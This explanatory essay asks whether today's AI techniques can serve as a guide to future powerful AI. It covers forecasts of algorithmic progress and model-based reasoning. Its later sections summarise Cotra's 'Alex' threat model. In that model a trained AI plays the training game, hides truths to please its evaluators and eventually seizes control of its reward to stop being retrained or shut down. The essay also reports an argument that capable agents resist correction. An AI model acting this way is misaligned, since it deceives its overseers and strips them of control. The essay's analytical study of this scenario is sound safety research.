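# Existing AI Techniques as a Guide to Future Powerful AI

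## The problem of reasoning about AI that does not yet exist

Powerful AI, which several authors call "transformative AI", is AI able to do most of the work of advancing science and technology, or to change society on a comparable scale. Nobody has built it, so nobody can examine it. One common way to reason about it is to start from existing techniques. Researchers assume that developers reach powerful AI by scaling up those techniques, without a fundamentally new invention, and work out how the resulting system would behave. They then judge how much of that behavior would carry over to the system developers actually build. Researchers use this method to choose which safety problems to work on, and forecasters use a version of it to estimate when powerful AI will arrive.

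The target system is the future AI that people want to understand. Because nobody can study it yet, every claim about it rests on a proxy, which is something available that people study in its place, such as a theory or a current chatbot. An argument about future AI that mentions no proxy usually still relies on one, namely its author's unstated picture of AI. People disagree about which proxies to trust and how much.

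### Why the decisions come first

For most technologies, it works well enough to release them in stages, watch for harm, and tighten safeguards where harm appears. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call this "observe and mitigate" in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks. They favour this procedure for most risks because early rules often backfire, but reject it for incidents that could significantly harm humanity, since the first observation may come too late. They cite the precedent of the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that nuclear weapons might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule this out through theoretical analysis. Unlike those physicists, who knew what kind of device they were analysing, AI researchers do not have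 a design for the system they need to analyse.

Governments face the same difficulty, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. For risks from future capabilities, the evidence available for the report came from proxies: modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis.

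There may be little time to decide. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, now write more than 90% of the code that the AI company Anthropic merges into its codebase. It also reports that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development led by agents rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Humans at Anthropic and other leading companies still set the higher-level direction and make the major go/no-go decisions, but the paper reports that the companies expect agents to develop their own successors, without human direction or review, between 2027 and 2028. A flaw in those agents could then pass into the systems they train and test, so choices about earlier systems would affect later ones that do not yet exist.

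### How present AI systems work

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units loosely inspired by the brain's neurons. The connections between units have adjustable strengths, called weights. No programmer writes the rules that a network follows. During training, an algorithm measures the error in the network's output on an example and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After a very large number of repetitions, the network performs well, often on examples that were not in its training data. Bengio and colleagues explain that in a network for images, the first layers might come to detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers faces or objects, although nobody specified those features. This approach is called deep learning when the network has many layers.

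Even developers, who know the training procedure in full detail, have to run experiments to find out what the trained AI system will do.

A large language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next word or word fragment in a text. This stage, called pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples and can occupy tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Pre-training gives the model broad knowledge, and a second stage, post-training, makes it a convenient assistant. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model's outputs are scored and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely in future. The score can come from people's preferences between answers or from an automatic check, such as whether the solution to a mathematics problem is correct. Reinforcement learning also underlies "reasoning"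 systems, which generate a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. To turn a model into an agent, developers connect it to tools such as a web browser or a computer's command line and let it run.

Scaling means using larger networks, more data, and above all more computing power in this process. Bengio and colleagues write that for most of the past decade, advances came largely from larger training runs. More recently, developers have gained more from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they are used. Scaling is central to the method because it lets people imagine a stronger system as a larger version of a known one, without having to imagine a new invention.

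Most of this reasoning is meant to clarify the problem of alignment, which Pistillo and colleagues define as getting AI systems to pursue goals that fit what people, including the developers, value or need, rather than goals that nobody intended. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a narrower conception in which a system is aligned when it reliably executes the tasks its users give it, so that reducing a language model's fabrications counts as alignment work. A system can be aligned in the narrower sense but not the broader one if it is competent at its tasks but pursues a goal its developers did not intend. Reinforcement learning is an obvious way this can happen, because the score used in training is only a measure of what the developers want. If people score answers by how convincing they look, training favours answers that look convincing.

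### What can stand in for the target system

Four proxies recur in the literature, and authors often mix them.

One approach is to reason about an idealised rational agent, a mathematical model of a decision-maker that always takes the action that best serves a fixed objective. The best-known argument of this kind is Stephen Omohundro's from 2008, which Taylor and colleagues (2016) summarise. An agent does better at almost any objective if nobody changes the objective or destroys the agent, and if it acquires more resources and greater cognitive capacity. So one should expect highly capable AI to resist correction and seek resources, whatever its builders wanted from it. The argument is attractive because it requires no knowledge of how anyone will build the AI. But it applies only so far as the real system resembles such an agent, and a trained neural network may not. The incentives also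 depend on how the idealised agent is designed. Taylor and colleagues discuss proposals in which a system is uncertain about its own objective and believes that its human operators know the right one. This could make it careful around them, though the usual incentives would return if it became confident in the wrong objective.

Humans are the only generally intelligent beings that anyone has been able to study at length. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that comparing a misaligned AI to a bad employee is "not that bad" a metaphor. He thought it failed to capture scale, since machines might take over virtually all important cognitive work, as if there were ten bad employees for every human. Others doubt that the comparison extends to motives. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, observes that artificial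 agents would not share humanity's evolutionary history, and so need not share drives such as a lust for power. It still reaches a worrying conclusion by reasoning from an idealised agent rather than from humans, since more resources help with nearly any goal.

Evolution serves as a proxy for the training process rather than for the trained system. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, yet it produced humans, who care about many things besides spreading their genes and use contraception. By analogy, training that selects for a high score might produce a system that aims at something other than the score. However, the analogy rests on a single case, and natural selection acts on genomes, whereas a training algorithm directly adjusts the network's connections.

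That leaves AI made from known techniques, which currently means mostly large language models and the agents built around them. The usual reason for studying these models, given in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), is that they are the most generally capable class of models and so seem the most suitable for learning about alignment. The paper adds that future agents, and perhaps future robots, may well have a language model or something like it at their centre. Researchers can also experiment on these systems, retrain them and inspect their weights, none of which is possible with an idealised agent. The drawback is that future powerful AI may turn out to be a different kind of system.

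### From "AI control" to extrapolated language models

Christiano made the case for this last proxy in *A possible stance for AI control research*, an essay listed on *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*. The essay probably dates from 2015 or 2016, because another of his posts linked to it on 19 November 2016, and the posts from the same blog that Taylor and colleagues cite run from September 2015 to April 2016. "AI control" had a different meaning then. Christiano (2016), in *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"*, used it for getting AI systems to try to do the right thing and not the wrong one, which is close to what most people now call alignment. Today the phrase more often refers to limiting the damage a system could do even if it is misaligned, and Shah and colleagues use it that way.

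In the essay, Christiano recommended working on "scalable" approaches, meaning ones that researchers could apply to contemporary systems and that would continue to work as AI improved. As an example of an approach that is not scalable, he described a method that depends on users understanding an agent's behaviour and giving reliable feedback on it afterwards. Such a method may work very well now but become less reliable as the agent's abilities grow. One reason he gave for focusing on current systems was that foreseeable techniques can serve as a concrete model for future ones.

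In November 2016 Paul Christiano coined the term "prosaic AGI" for human-level AI that developers build without fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. In 2022 Ajeya Cotra described step by step how a company might train powerful AI with the methods available then and what could go wrong. The same year, Holden Karnofsky proposed "nearcasting", or answering strategic questions as if powerful AI arrived in a world much like the present one. Shah and colleagues made a similar assumption in a leading developer's 2025 safety plan, which takes the current approach to building AI to remain dominant for the foreseeable future. They did so partly because they believe it and partly because a mitigation strategy would be infeasible without "a basic model of how AI will be developed".

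In May 2026 the essayist Scott Alexander went further in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He called extrapolating from the scaling of language models the best way to forecast AI progress, and argued that it may work even if powerful AI needs a new kind of system.

The meaning of "existing techniques" changed over these years. Christiano wrote his essay before the invention of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Astral Codex Ten dates the transformer to 2017 and the first chatbots of the current type to 2022. Christiano was reasoning from deep learning and reinforcement learning in general, while Alexander is reasoning from a specific product line with several years of measurements.

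### The best available guide and the correct prediction

The modest form of the thesis is that AI made from known techniques is at least as good a guide to powerful AI as any other description we can now give in enough detail to reason from, though it is probably wrong in places. Christiano recommended this model without predicting that it would prove right. He thought it useful "even if this model is very likely to be wrong". In the same essay he wrote that the control problem was unlikely to become relevant soon, or to concern systems that used only the techniques then most promising. A few months or a year later he put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10%.

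It is a different and much stronger claim that present techniques will certainly lead to powerful AI. Some invented numbers show how far apart the two are. Suppose a researcher gives a 20% chance to powerful AI from known techniques, and spreads the other 80% evenly over forty unfamiliar designs, at 2% each. Known techniques are then probably not how it will happen, by four to one. They are also ten times likelier than any other single design the researcher could choose to study. (The example is a little generous to the thesis. The forty other designs might have something in common that one could study instead, and people who prefer abstract theory hope for exactly that.)

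Different evidence therefore bears on each claim. Astral Codex Ten mentions two prominent sceptics of language models: Yann LeCun, who thinks the first AGI may come from deep learning but not from language models, and Gary Marcus, who expects a combination of deep learning with something else. If either is right, the strong claim is false, but the modest one could still hold. To refute the modest claim, a critic must offer a better proxy or show that this one misleads people so badly that they would do better without it.

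Existing techniques could be the best available guide to future powerful AI and still be too poor a guide to act on. Shah and colleagues seem aware of this. They argue that current methods will continue mainly over a five-year horizon, to 2030, and concede that if developers abandoned those methods for a new approach, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate and they would have to reconsider fundamentally.

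Alexander's version concerns the pace of progress, whereas Christiano wanted a model of how future systems would work so that he could look for ways to align them. A trend line might predict roughly the right year for powerful AI without indicating whether the system will do what its developers intend.

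## What counts as a new development

Researchers publish new AI techniques every week, so people who say powerful AI will arrive "without new developments" can't mean it literally. The phrase covers at least three assumptions, each of which leads to a different forecast and gives safety researchers a different system to study.

In the fixed-methods reading, which is the most literal, developers keep the techniques of a chosen date, including the network design, training procedure and data preparation, and add only computing power and data. Cotra's 2022 scenario comes close to this.

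The no-new-principles reading allows developers to redesign the network, speed up training or combine known techniques in a new way, as long as they don't need a fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. Christiano defined prosaic AGI in this sense.

The continued-trend reading allows for inventions of any kind. A forecaster assumes that a measured trend, such as scores on standard tests, will continue at about its past rate. Researchers were inventing things throughout the period the trend covers, so extending it means assuming that they will keep inventing at the usual pace. Alexander's forecasts from the scaling of language models work this way.

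### Two test cases

A forecaster reasoning from existing techniques at the end of 2016 would have been doing so shortly before the transformer appeared, and one at the end of 2023 shortly before reasoning models did.

In 2016 the usual network for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads a text one word at a time and keeps a memory of what came before. The transformer appeared the following year and lets each position in the text draw directly on the others. A forecaster who assumed that methods would stay fixed would have imagined enormous LSTMs and been a long way off. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small versions of both designs. Their LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as their transformer to predict text with modest accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher accuracy. They extrapolate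 a gap of about 77 times at the scale of 2017 training runs.

On the no-new-principles reading, the transformer is a very large but ordinary improvement, because it is still a neural network that learns in the usual way. On the continued-trend reading, it is one of the inventions the forecaster expected but could not name.

Reasoning models, which arrived in the autumn of 2024, combine step-by-step answers with reinforcement learning. In 2023, researchers already knew that models did better when asked to work step by step, and reinforcement learning was decades old. But no leading developer was yet selling a model trained this way, so a strict fixed-methods forecaster would exclude them. Most people who use the no-new-principles reading would include them as a new combination of known techniques. Even that is a matter of judgement, since *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and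 colleagues, 2025) calls the rise of reasoning models a "paradigm shift".

Ho and colleagues also extrapolated the capabilities of the best models in a straight line from the start of September 2024, which they chose because it was the least favourable date. The line was slightly too low over the next year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a similar result using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The best score on that index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, a change that roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. The trend therefore accounted for some invention, but less than actually occurred.

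| Reading | Transformer, seen from 2016 | Reasoning models, seen from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed methods | Excluded | Excluded, if applied strictly |
| No new principles | Allowed, as a better network design | Allowed, as a new combination of known techniques (some would dispute this) |
| Continued trend | Expected in aggregate, without a name | Expected in part, since progress then ran ahead of the trend |

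### How much better methods add

The choice of reading matters a great deal for forecasts, and the arithmetic is simple. Forecasters measure training compute by counting the arithmetic operations in a training run. They measure algorithmic efficiency by asking how many times more compute an older reference method would need to reach the same performance. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as the product of the two:

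effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If better methods halve the compute needed for some result, they help a developer achieve it as much as doubling its stock of chips would.

Suppose algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, the central estimate of Ho and colleagues. Over three years, better methods alone would multiply efficiency by 6 × 6 × 6 = 216, a gain the fixed-methods reading leaves out. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the omitted gain would be 27-fold.

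Bengio and colleagues estimate that physical compute for the most compute-intensive models also grows about fivefold a year, or 125-fold over three years. A forecaster who holds methods fixed expects only that increase. One who adds a threefold yearly gain in efficiency expects 3,375 times as much effective compute after three years, and one who adds a sixfold gain expects 27,000 times as much. With fixed methods and the same growth in hardware, developers would need more than six years to reach the 27,000-fold increase. Epoch AI relays Alexander's argument that Bio Anchors, Cotra's forecast of when powerful AI would arrive, may have been more than a decade too late because it assumed too little progress in methods.

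### Where the sixfold estimate comes from

To measure algorithmic progress, researchers need to know the training compute, capability, and release date of many models. Companies often keep the training compute secret. Most tests also become too easy within months or a few years, so long series of comparable scores are scarce.

An influential 2024 study avoided this problem by measuring how well 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023 predicted text. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the study's result as a halving of the necessary compute every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), or an efficiency gain of about 2.7 times a year. An earlier estimate for image recognition was a halving every nine months, with an even wider interval.

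Ho and colleagues took a different route and joined 38 tests into a single scale. They assumed that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty, and that it follows an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100% as capability rises. They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models. Two models could then appear on the same scale even if nobody had given them the same test. Next, they related capability to compute:

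capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Estimating k required models of different sizes built with the same methods. Only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's LLaMA, and their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

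The estimate of k is weak because it rests on only twelve models. The LLaMA 2 family alone implies a fourfold yearly gain, LLaMA 3.1 implies a twentyfold one, and the full range is 1 to 50. Epoch AI surveys this and other estimates and offers a personal best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Compounded over three years, that interval becomes 8 to 125,000, so the exact figure of 216 is unreliable. It still seems safe to say that methods improve several times over each year, since studies using different approaches agree on that much.

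Some researchers think frontier performance still depends mostly on compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and attributed 80–90% of frontier performance to training compute. Shared improvements in methods multiplied effective compute by only 7.5 over the period. But a 7.5-fold gain in less than two years is at least threefold a year, close to the 2024 estimate. The share credited to methods looks small mainly because compute in the sample rose nearly 5,000-fold between the top model of the first period and that of the last. That is much faster than the fivefold yearly growth Bengio and colleagues report, so the split may depend as much on which two models are compared as on trends in the field.

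### A few inventions that grow with scale

Ho and colleagues had to assume that an improvement in methods helps equally at every scale, because they lacked the data to test this. Gundlach and colleagues tested the assumption and found that it is false for the most important improvements.

They started from the 2024 study, whose figures imply that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and asked which inventions had produced this gain. They mainly used ablation, which means removing one improvement from a model and measuring how much more compute the model then needs. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying their separate gains, including the move from the LSTM, gave a predicted total of 21.7 times, but together they made the experiment's small models only 7.9 times more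 efficient.

Two changes behaved differently, because their benefit grew with the size of the training run. One was the switch from the LSTM to the transformer. The other was a 2022 correction, known as Chinchilla scaling, to how developers divide compute between a larger network and more training data. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, these two account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. (An earlier version of the paper, which MIT FutureTech, the authors' laboratory, summarised, gave 91% for the runs of 2025.)

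This makes the measured rate of progress depend on the starting point. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Suppose that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale. If developers adopted the transformer in 2018 and then changed only the size of their training runs, a study that uses the LSTM as its reference would report a tenfold gain in algorithms by 2025, while one that uses the transformer would report none.

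So the 216 in the worked example probably overstates the gain that has to come from future inventions. Part of the measured gain came from running known methods at a larger scale, and a forecaster who holds today's methods fixed already counts that part. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which draws on the paper's first version, gives an idea of the size of the effect. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 when measured along the actual growth of training runs, but only 155-fold when measured at a fixed, fairly small run size. The corresponding doubling times are about 7 and 13 months.

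These results are shaky at large scales. Epoch AI points out that Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs with under 10^17 operations and extrapolated to 10^23. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to Byrnes, lists techniques in the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 that Gundlach and colleagues did not test, including new ways of dividing a network into specialised parts. Forethought cites evidence that this sort of division helps more at larger scale, although Gundlach and colleagues treated its benefit as a constant factor of two.

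Byrnes concludes that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core learning algorithm have added less than a factor of ten since 2018, or roughly 30% a year. He warns that he is no expert on training language models, and he raised the figure from 3–5 after readers objected. He does not deny that models have improved greatly. He thinks much of the improvement lies elsewhere, for instance in better training data, and an experiment supports him there. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of year-by-year recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times more efficient and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. (Better data is an awkward case for the fixed-methods reading, which allows more data but presumably not a new way of choosing it.)

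Byrnes also argues that some of the most important changes do not fit the idea of efficiency at all, and his leading example is reasoning. The AI companies' own figures support this. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training, and proposed it as a yardstick for the industry. Anthropic's chief science officer replied with the company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls the closely related measure of loss an excellent research tool but notes that it does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability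 index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pre-training result than its reasoning model o3 but scored lower, at 137 against 149.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measures this for open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier. Estimates based only on pre-training, like the 2024 study's, therefore miss a large part of recent progress. This error runs in the opposite direction from the one Byrnes raises about the LSTM, and it is hard to say which is bigger. Kaplan, who has access to non-public figures, says rapid algorithmic progress is why most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training.

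### Counting on inventions that nobody can name

A critic can object that the continued-trend reading is a cheat, because the forecaster promises to reason from existing techniques but then counts on a large gain from inventions nobody has made yet. If the forecaster cannot say what these inventions are, it is hard to see why anyone should expect them to arrive on schedule.

The usual reply is that a total can be predictable even when its parts are not. A life insurer can estimate fairly well how many customers will die next year without knowing which ones. Similarly, a forecaster in 2016 could have expected researchers to find something new without being able to describe the transformer. This reply depends on a record of steady progress, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports that algorithmic efficiency has improved steadily and exponentially for about a decade.

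But the insurer's method works because there are many deaths and no single one matters much to the total. If two changes produced 88% of the gains, algorithmic progress looks much less like that, and a steady decade could be luck. Gundlach and colleagues suggest instead that progress was steady because developers increased training compute at a regular pace, about 4.1 times a year for notable models, and the benefits of the transformer grew with it. This partly answers the critic, since fewer unnamed inventions are then needed to explain the trend. It also makes the trend more fragile. If growth in compute slowed, efficiency gains would slow too, and a forecaster who extended the two trends separately would be wrong about both.

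How much this matters depends on how people measure efficiency. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the distortion is small if a company compares this year's methods with last year's instead of with the LSTM. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with three times as many in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 operations, so the new methods appear about 3.3 times more efficient. Testing the new methods at the 2025 scale would have shown a gain of 2.5 times, so the first figure is somewhat too high. Davidson is guessing at how companies do the calculation, and he asks them to publish the data.

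Trends can also bend. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, looked at each company's own best models and found that the 2024 acceleration was really OpenAI's. Anthropic's models show a similar doubling of pace, but in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both jumps have the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, a single invention was enough to double the speed of progress at each company, and no earlier trend line would have given the date. (The evidence for a break is itself imperfect. The method that Ho and colleagues used to detect accelerations gave false alarms in 38% of simulations on average, and it placed the break several months before reasoning models came out.)

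Still, an error of that size is tolerable for many purposes. Someone who extended the trend in September 2024 would have been slightly too pessimistic about the following year. Ho and colleagues found that every model that advanced the frontier in that year was a reasoning model, so a forecast that held methods fixed from the same date would have missed all of them. The continued-trend reading does assume new inventions, as the critic says, but there is much less evidence for the fixed-methods reading's assumption that invention stops.

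### What a trend line leaves out

The continued-trend reading is accurate because it leaves out detail. A trend line can show roughly how capable a future system will be, but very little about how it will work inside. A forecaster in 2023 might have predicted the capability scores of 2025 fairly well without suspecting that the best models would write out thousands of words of reasoning before answering. The written reasoning was more useful for safety researchers to know about than the scores, since people can read it and look for signs of trouble.

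Different kinds of training can also produce the same level of capability. The Sonnet models illustrate that a developer can raise capability through reinforcement learning while pre-training performance hardly changes. Because reinforcement learning can also favour answers that only look good, two systems at the same point on the index might need quite different safeguards. Radar Digital reports that Kaplan raised a related worry about Pachocki's yardstick: if companies agreed to limit only pre-training, they might turn to more reinforcement learning and create new alignment risks.

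A researcher who assumes that methods stay fixed can build a small version of the future system, experiment on it and inspect it, but it will resemble the real one less with each change in technique. The assumption is perhaps most useful as a cautious baseline for what developers could do with more chips, even without new ideas.

The no-new-principles reading falls in between, and it suits alignment research better than the other two. The researcher keeps the features that have lasted, such as a large network that learns by prediction and then by reinforcement, and leaves the details open. Pachocki gives some reason to think these features are fundamental. He sees the many techniques of modern AI as mostly ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from one much simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. He also calls that process "less interpretable", so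 even a researcher who correctly identifies what will last may not know what goes on inside it. The reading also depends on judging which ideas are fundamental, which is much easier after an invention than before it.

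## How a model of AI stands in for an unknown system

Suppose a researcher has settled on the features of today's AI that will probably last, such as a large network that learns by prediction and then by reinforcement. She still has to get from those features to a conclusion about a system nobody has built. Model-based reasoning does this in three steps. The researcher describes a simplified system, derives how it would behave, and judges which results transfer to the target system. ("Model" here has its older scientific meaning of a simplified description, as opposed to a trained network.)

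Scientists worked this way long before AI. In 2006 the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith described it as an indirect strategy, in which scientists specify and explore a hypothetical system and only then ask how far the real one resembles it. A standard example, which the philosopher Michael Weisberg has discussed at length, is Vito Volterra's work in the 1920s on fish in the Adriatic. Fishing had declined during the First World War, and predatory fish had made up a larger share of the catch. To find out why, Volterra imagined a population of prey, V, and a population of predators, P, that change over time as follows:

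dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP

Here r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, a is how readily predators catch prey, and b is how efficiently they turn prey into offspring. The two populations rise and fall in cycles. Averaged over a cycle, V equals m/(ab) and P equals r/a. Fishing removes both kinds of fish, which lowers r and raises m, so on average there are more prey and fewer predators. When fishing declines, the reverse happens and predators gain, as they did during the war.

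Volterra's equations leave out the seasons, the ages of the fish, and any limit on how many prey the sea can feed. They still gave a good answer to his question, and he could check that answer against records of the catch. A researcher studying future AI can describe a system and derive results in much the same way, but has no data from that system to check them against.

### Which parts of a model to trust

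Mary Hesse's 1963 book *Models and Analogies in Science* offers a vocabulary for the last step. When physicists compare a gas to billiard balls, they know that some properties carry over, such as motion and impact, and that others do not, such as colour. Hesse called these the positive analogy and the negative analogy. She called the properties whose status nobody knows yet the neutral analogy. The neutral analogy is the useful part, because it is where a model can suggest something new about its target.

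The philosopher Wendy Parker, who works on climate models, argues that people should judge a model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose, which also depends on who uses it and how. A false model can therefore answer some questions well and others badly. For example, an underground railway map that distorts distances can still show someone where to change trains, but it may mislead someone deciding whether to walk. So calling a model of future AI unrealistic is a weak objection unless the critic also names a question that the model answers badly because of the unrealistic part.

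### Alex, an imaginary scientist

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described an unusually detailed model of powerful AI in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a single AI system, Alex, to do the work of a research scientist at a computer.

Magma trains Alex with a method that Cotra calls human feedback on diverse tasks. Alex first learns to predict what it will see next in many kinds of data, then to imitate what people do at a computer. Magma then uses reinforcement learning to train it on tasks such as mathematics problems, games, programming and business advice. Each attempt at a task is an "episode", a long series of observations and actions, and training pushes Alex to earn as much reward as possible before the episode ends. The reward comes partly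 from people who judge Alex's work and partly from automatic measures such as game scores. Cotra chose this method because developers had already used every part of it. Alex differs from the systems of 2022 in the scale and design of its network, the quality of its data, and the range and difficulty of its tasks.

She makes three assumptions:

- **Racing forward.** Companies try to train the most powerful systems they can, and do not pause before those systems could defeat all of humanity combined.
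- **The method scales far.** With larger networks and harder tasks, the same training strategy eventually produces systems that can advance frontier science on their own.
- **Naive safety effort.** Companies work hard on everyday safety, but take only the most basic and obvious precautions against an AI takeover.

Cotra considers the assumption about scaling plausible enough to examine but does not defend it. She adopts the other two as a starting point, without claiming they are true, to explore what would happen if nobody made a special effort. She concludes that if all three hold, an AI takeover is more likely than not.

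She also says that she expects powerful AI to arrive differently from Alex. In her main forecast, progress is slower, several specialised systems divide the work, and developers keep improving systems already in use. She gave powerful AI more than a 5% chance of arriving within ten years, and thought that the sooner it arrived, the more it would resemble Alex.

In Hesse's terms, the prediction and reinforcement stages belong to the positive analogy. The single giant training run, which Cotra included to simplify the explanation, belongs to the negative analogy. The derivation is about what Alex would end up trying to do, which belongs to the neutral analogy.

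### From training to takeover

The derivation has five steps, two of which are premises. The first premise is that Magma trains Alex to be capable and to behave acceptably as far as its evaluators can tell. The second is that the training works, so Alex understands the world broadly and can make creative plans for long-term goals. Cotra supports the second premise by arguing that a language model cannot memorise all the different kinds of text it must predict very accurately, so training pushes it towards general principles.

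In the next step, Alex understands its own situation. It knows that it is a machine learning system, how people train it, and what its evaluators believe and overlook. Cotra thinks this would be about as obvious to Alex as the fact that objects fall. Magma wants Alex to automate AI research, among other things, which requires understanding how people train systems like Alex. She expects that even if Magma tried to censor the most obvious clues, enough others would remain for Alex to work this out.

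Alex then learns to "play the training game", which means making its behaviour look as good as possible to Magma and knowingly departing from what Magma wants wherever that earns more reward. Departing can earn more because evaluators make mistakes. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably earn more reward by hiding the discovery than by reporting it.

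Suppose Alex trains on 1,000 kinds of task, and an honest answer earns the top score on 990 of them. On the other ten, the evaluators share a mistaken belief, and answers that agree with it score higher than honest ones, so a system that is always honest loses some reward. Training would favour a system that works out what the evaluators want to hear, because it gets the top score on all 1,000, although the two systems behave identically on the 990. Better evaluators might reduce the ten to two, but the second system would still score higher.

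This is why Cotra thinks simple safety measures would not invalidate the derivation. She discusses several in the *Appendices* to her essay. For instance, Magma could have Alex talk to third-graders while sixth-graders judge its honesty, then to sixth-graders while ninth-graders judge, and so on, in the hope that Alex learns always to be honest. But Alex would know that the series has to stop at the best-informed people Magma can hire, and could aim to please them. More varied training might make things worse, because a system that keeps meeting unfamiliar situations gains less from fixed habits and more from working out how to get the most reward in each one.

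So far the damage is limited, and Cotra compares it to what employees and politicians do all the time. In the last step, Magma puts Alex to work, and hundreds of thousands or millions of copies do research much faster than people could. Some of that research leads to better chips and more copies. Magma's staff lose track of the details and have to base rewards on crude signs, such as whether profits are rising.

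Cotra then argues that if Alex still seeks reward, its best strategy is eventually to seize the process that determines its reward and defend it against humans, who would never have given it the maximum all the time. If Alex has acquired other motives, it can probably pursue them better once humans can't retrain it or shut it down. She grants that those motives might be benevolent. But even a benevolent Alex would have had to play the training game as well as any other Alex, or training would have pushed it away from benevolence, so good behaviour in training is little evidence of good motives. If Magma catches an early attempt to seize control and punishes it, Alex may learn to wait for a better opportunity.

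Some of these steps depend on how Magma trains Alex, and others would apply to any system as capable as Alex.

| Step | What it mainly rests on |
|---|---|
| Magma trains Alex to be capable and to behave well under observation | Training method (premise) |
| Alex becomes a broadly competent, creative planner | Competence (premise) |
| Alex understands its training and its evaluators | Competence |
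| Alex plays the training game | Training method, given that understanding |
| Alex tries to take control in order to secure reward | Training method, plus the competence and opportunity to succeed |
| Alex tries to take control for some other motive | Competence and opportunity, plus motives that conflict with human control |

The division is approximate. Alex learns something about its evaluators from human feedback, so the training method contributes a little to the third row. Cotra also uses the training game to argue against benevolent motives, so the last row depends on the method more than it appears to. Still, someone who doubts that developers will keep training AI with rewards should mostly doubt the fourth and fifth rows.

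### Does training on reward produce a reward-seeker?

The best-known objection to this kind of reasoning comes from Alex Turner, an alignment researcher. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, published the same month as Cotra's essay, he disputes the idea that a system trained with reward will come to want reward above all else.

His objection concerns policy-gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms. In the simplest version, the algorithm adds up the rewards that follow an action. This sum is the return, G:

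G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The factor γ, which is at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. The algorithm then adjusts the network:

change in weights = α × G × (the direction that makes the action more likely)

where α is a small step size. G determines how strongly the algorithm reinforces an action. But G is a number that the algorithm uses from outside, and nothing in the formula requires the network to represent it or care about it.

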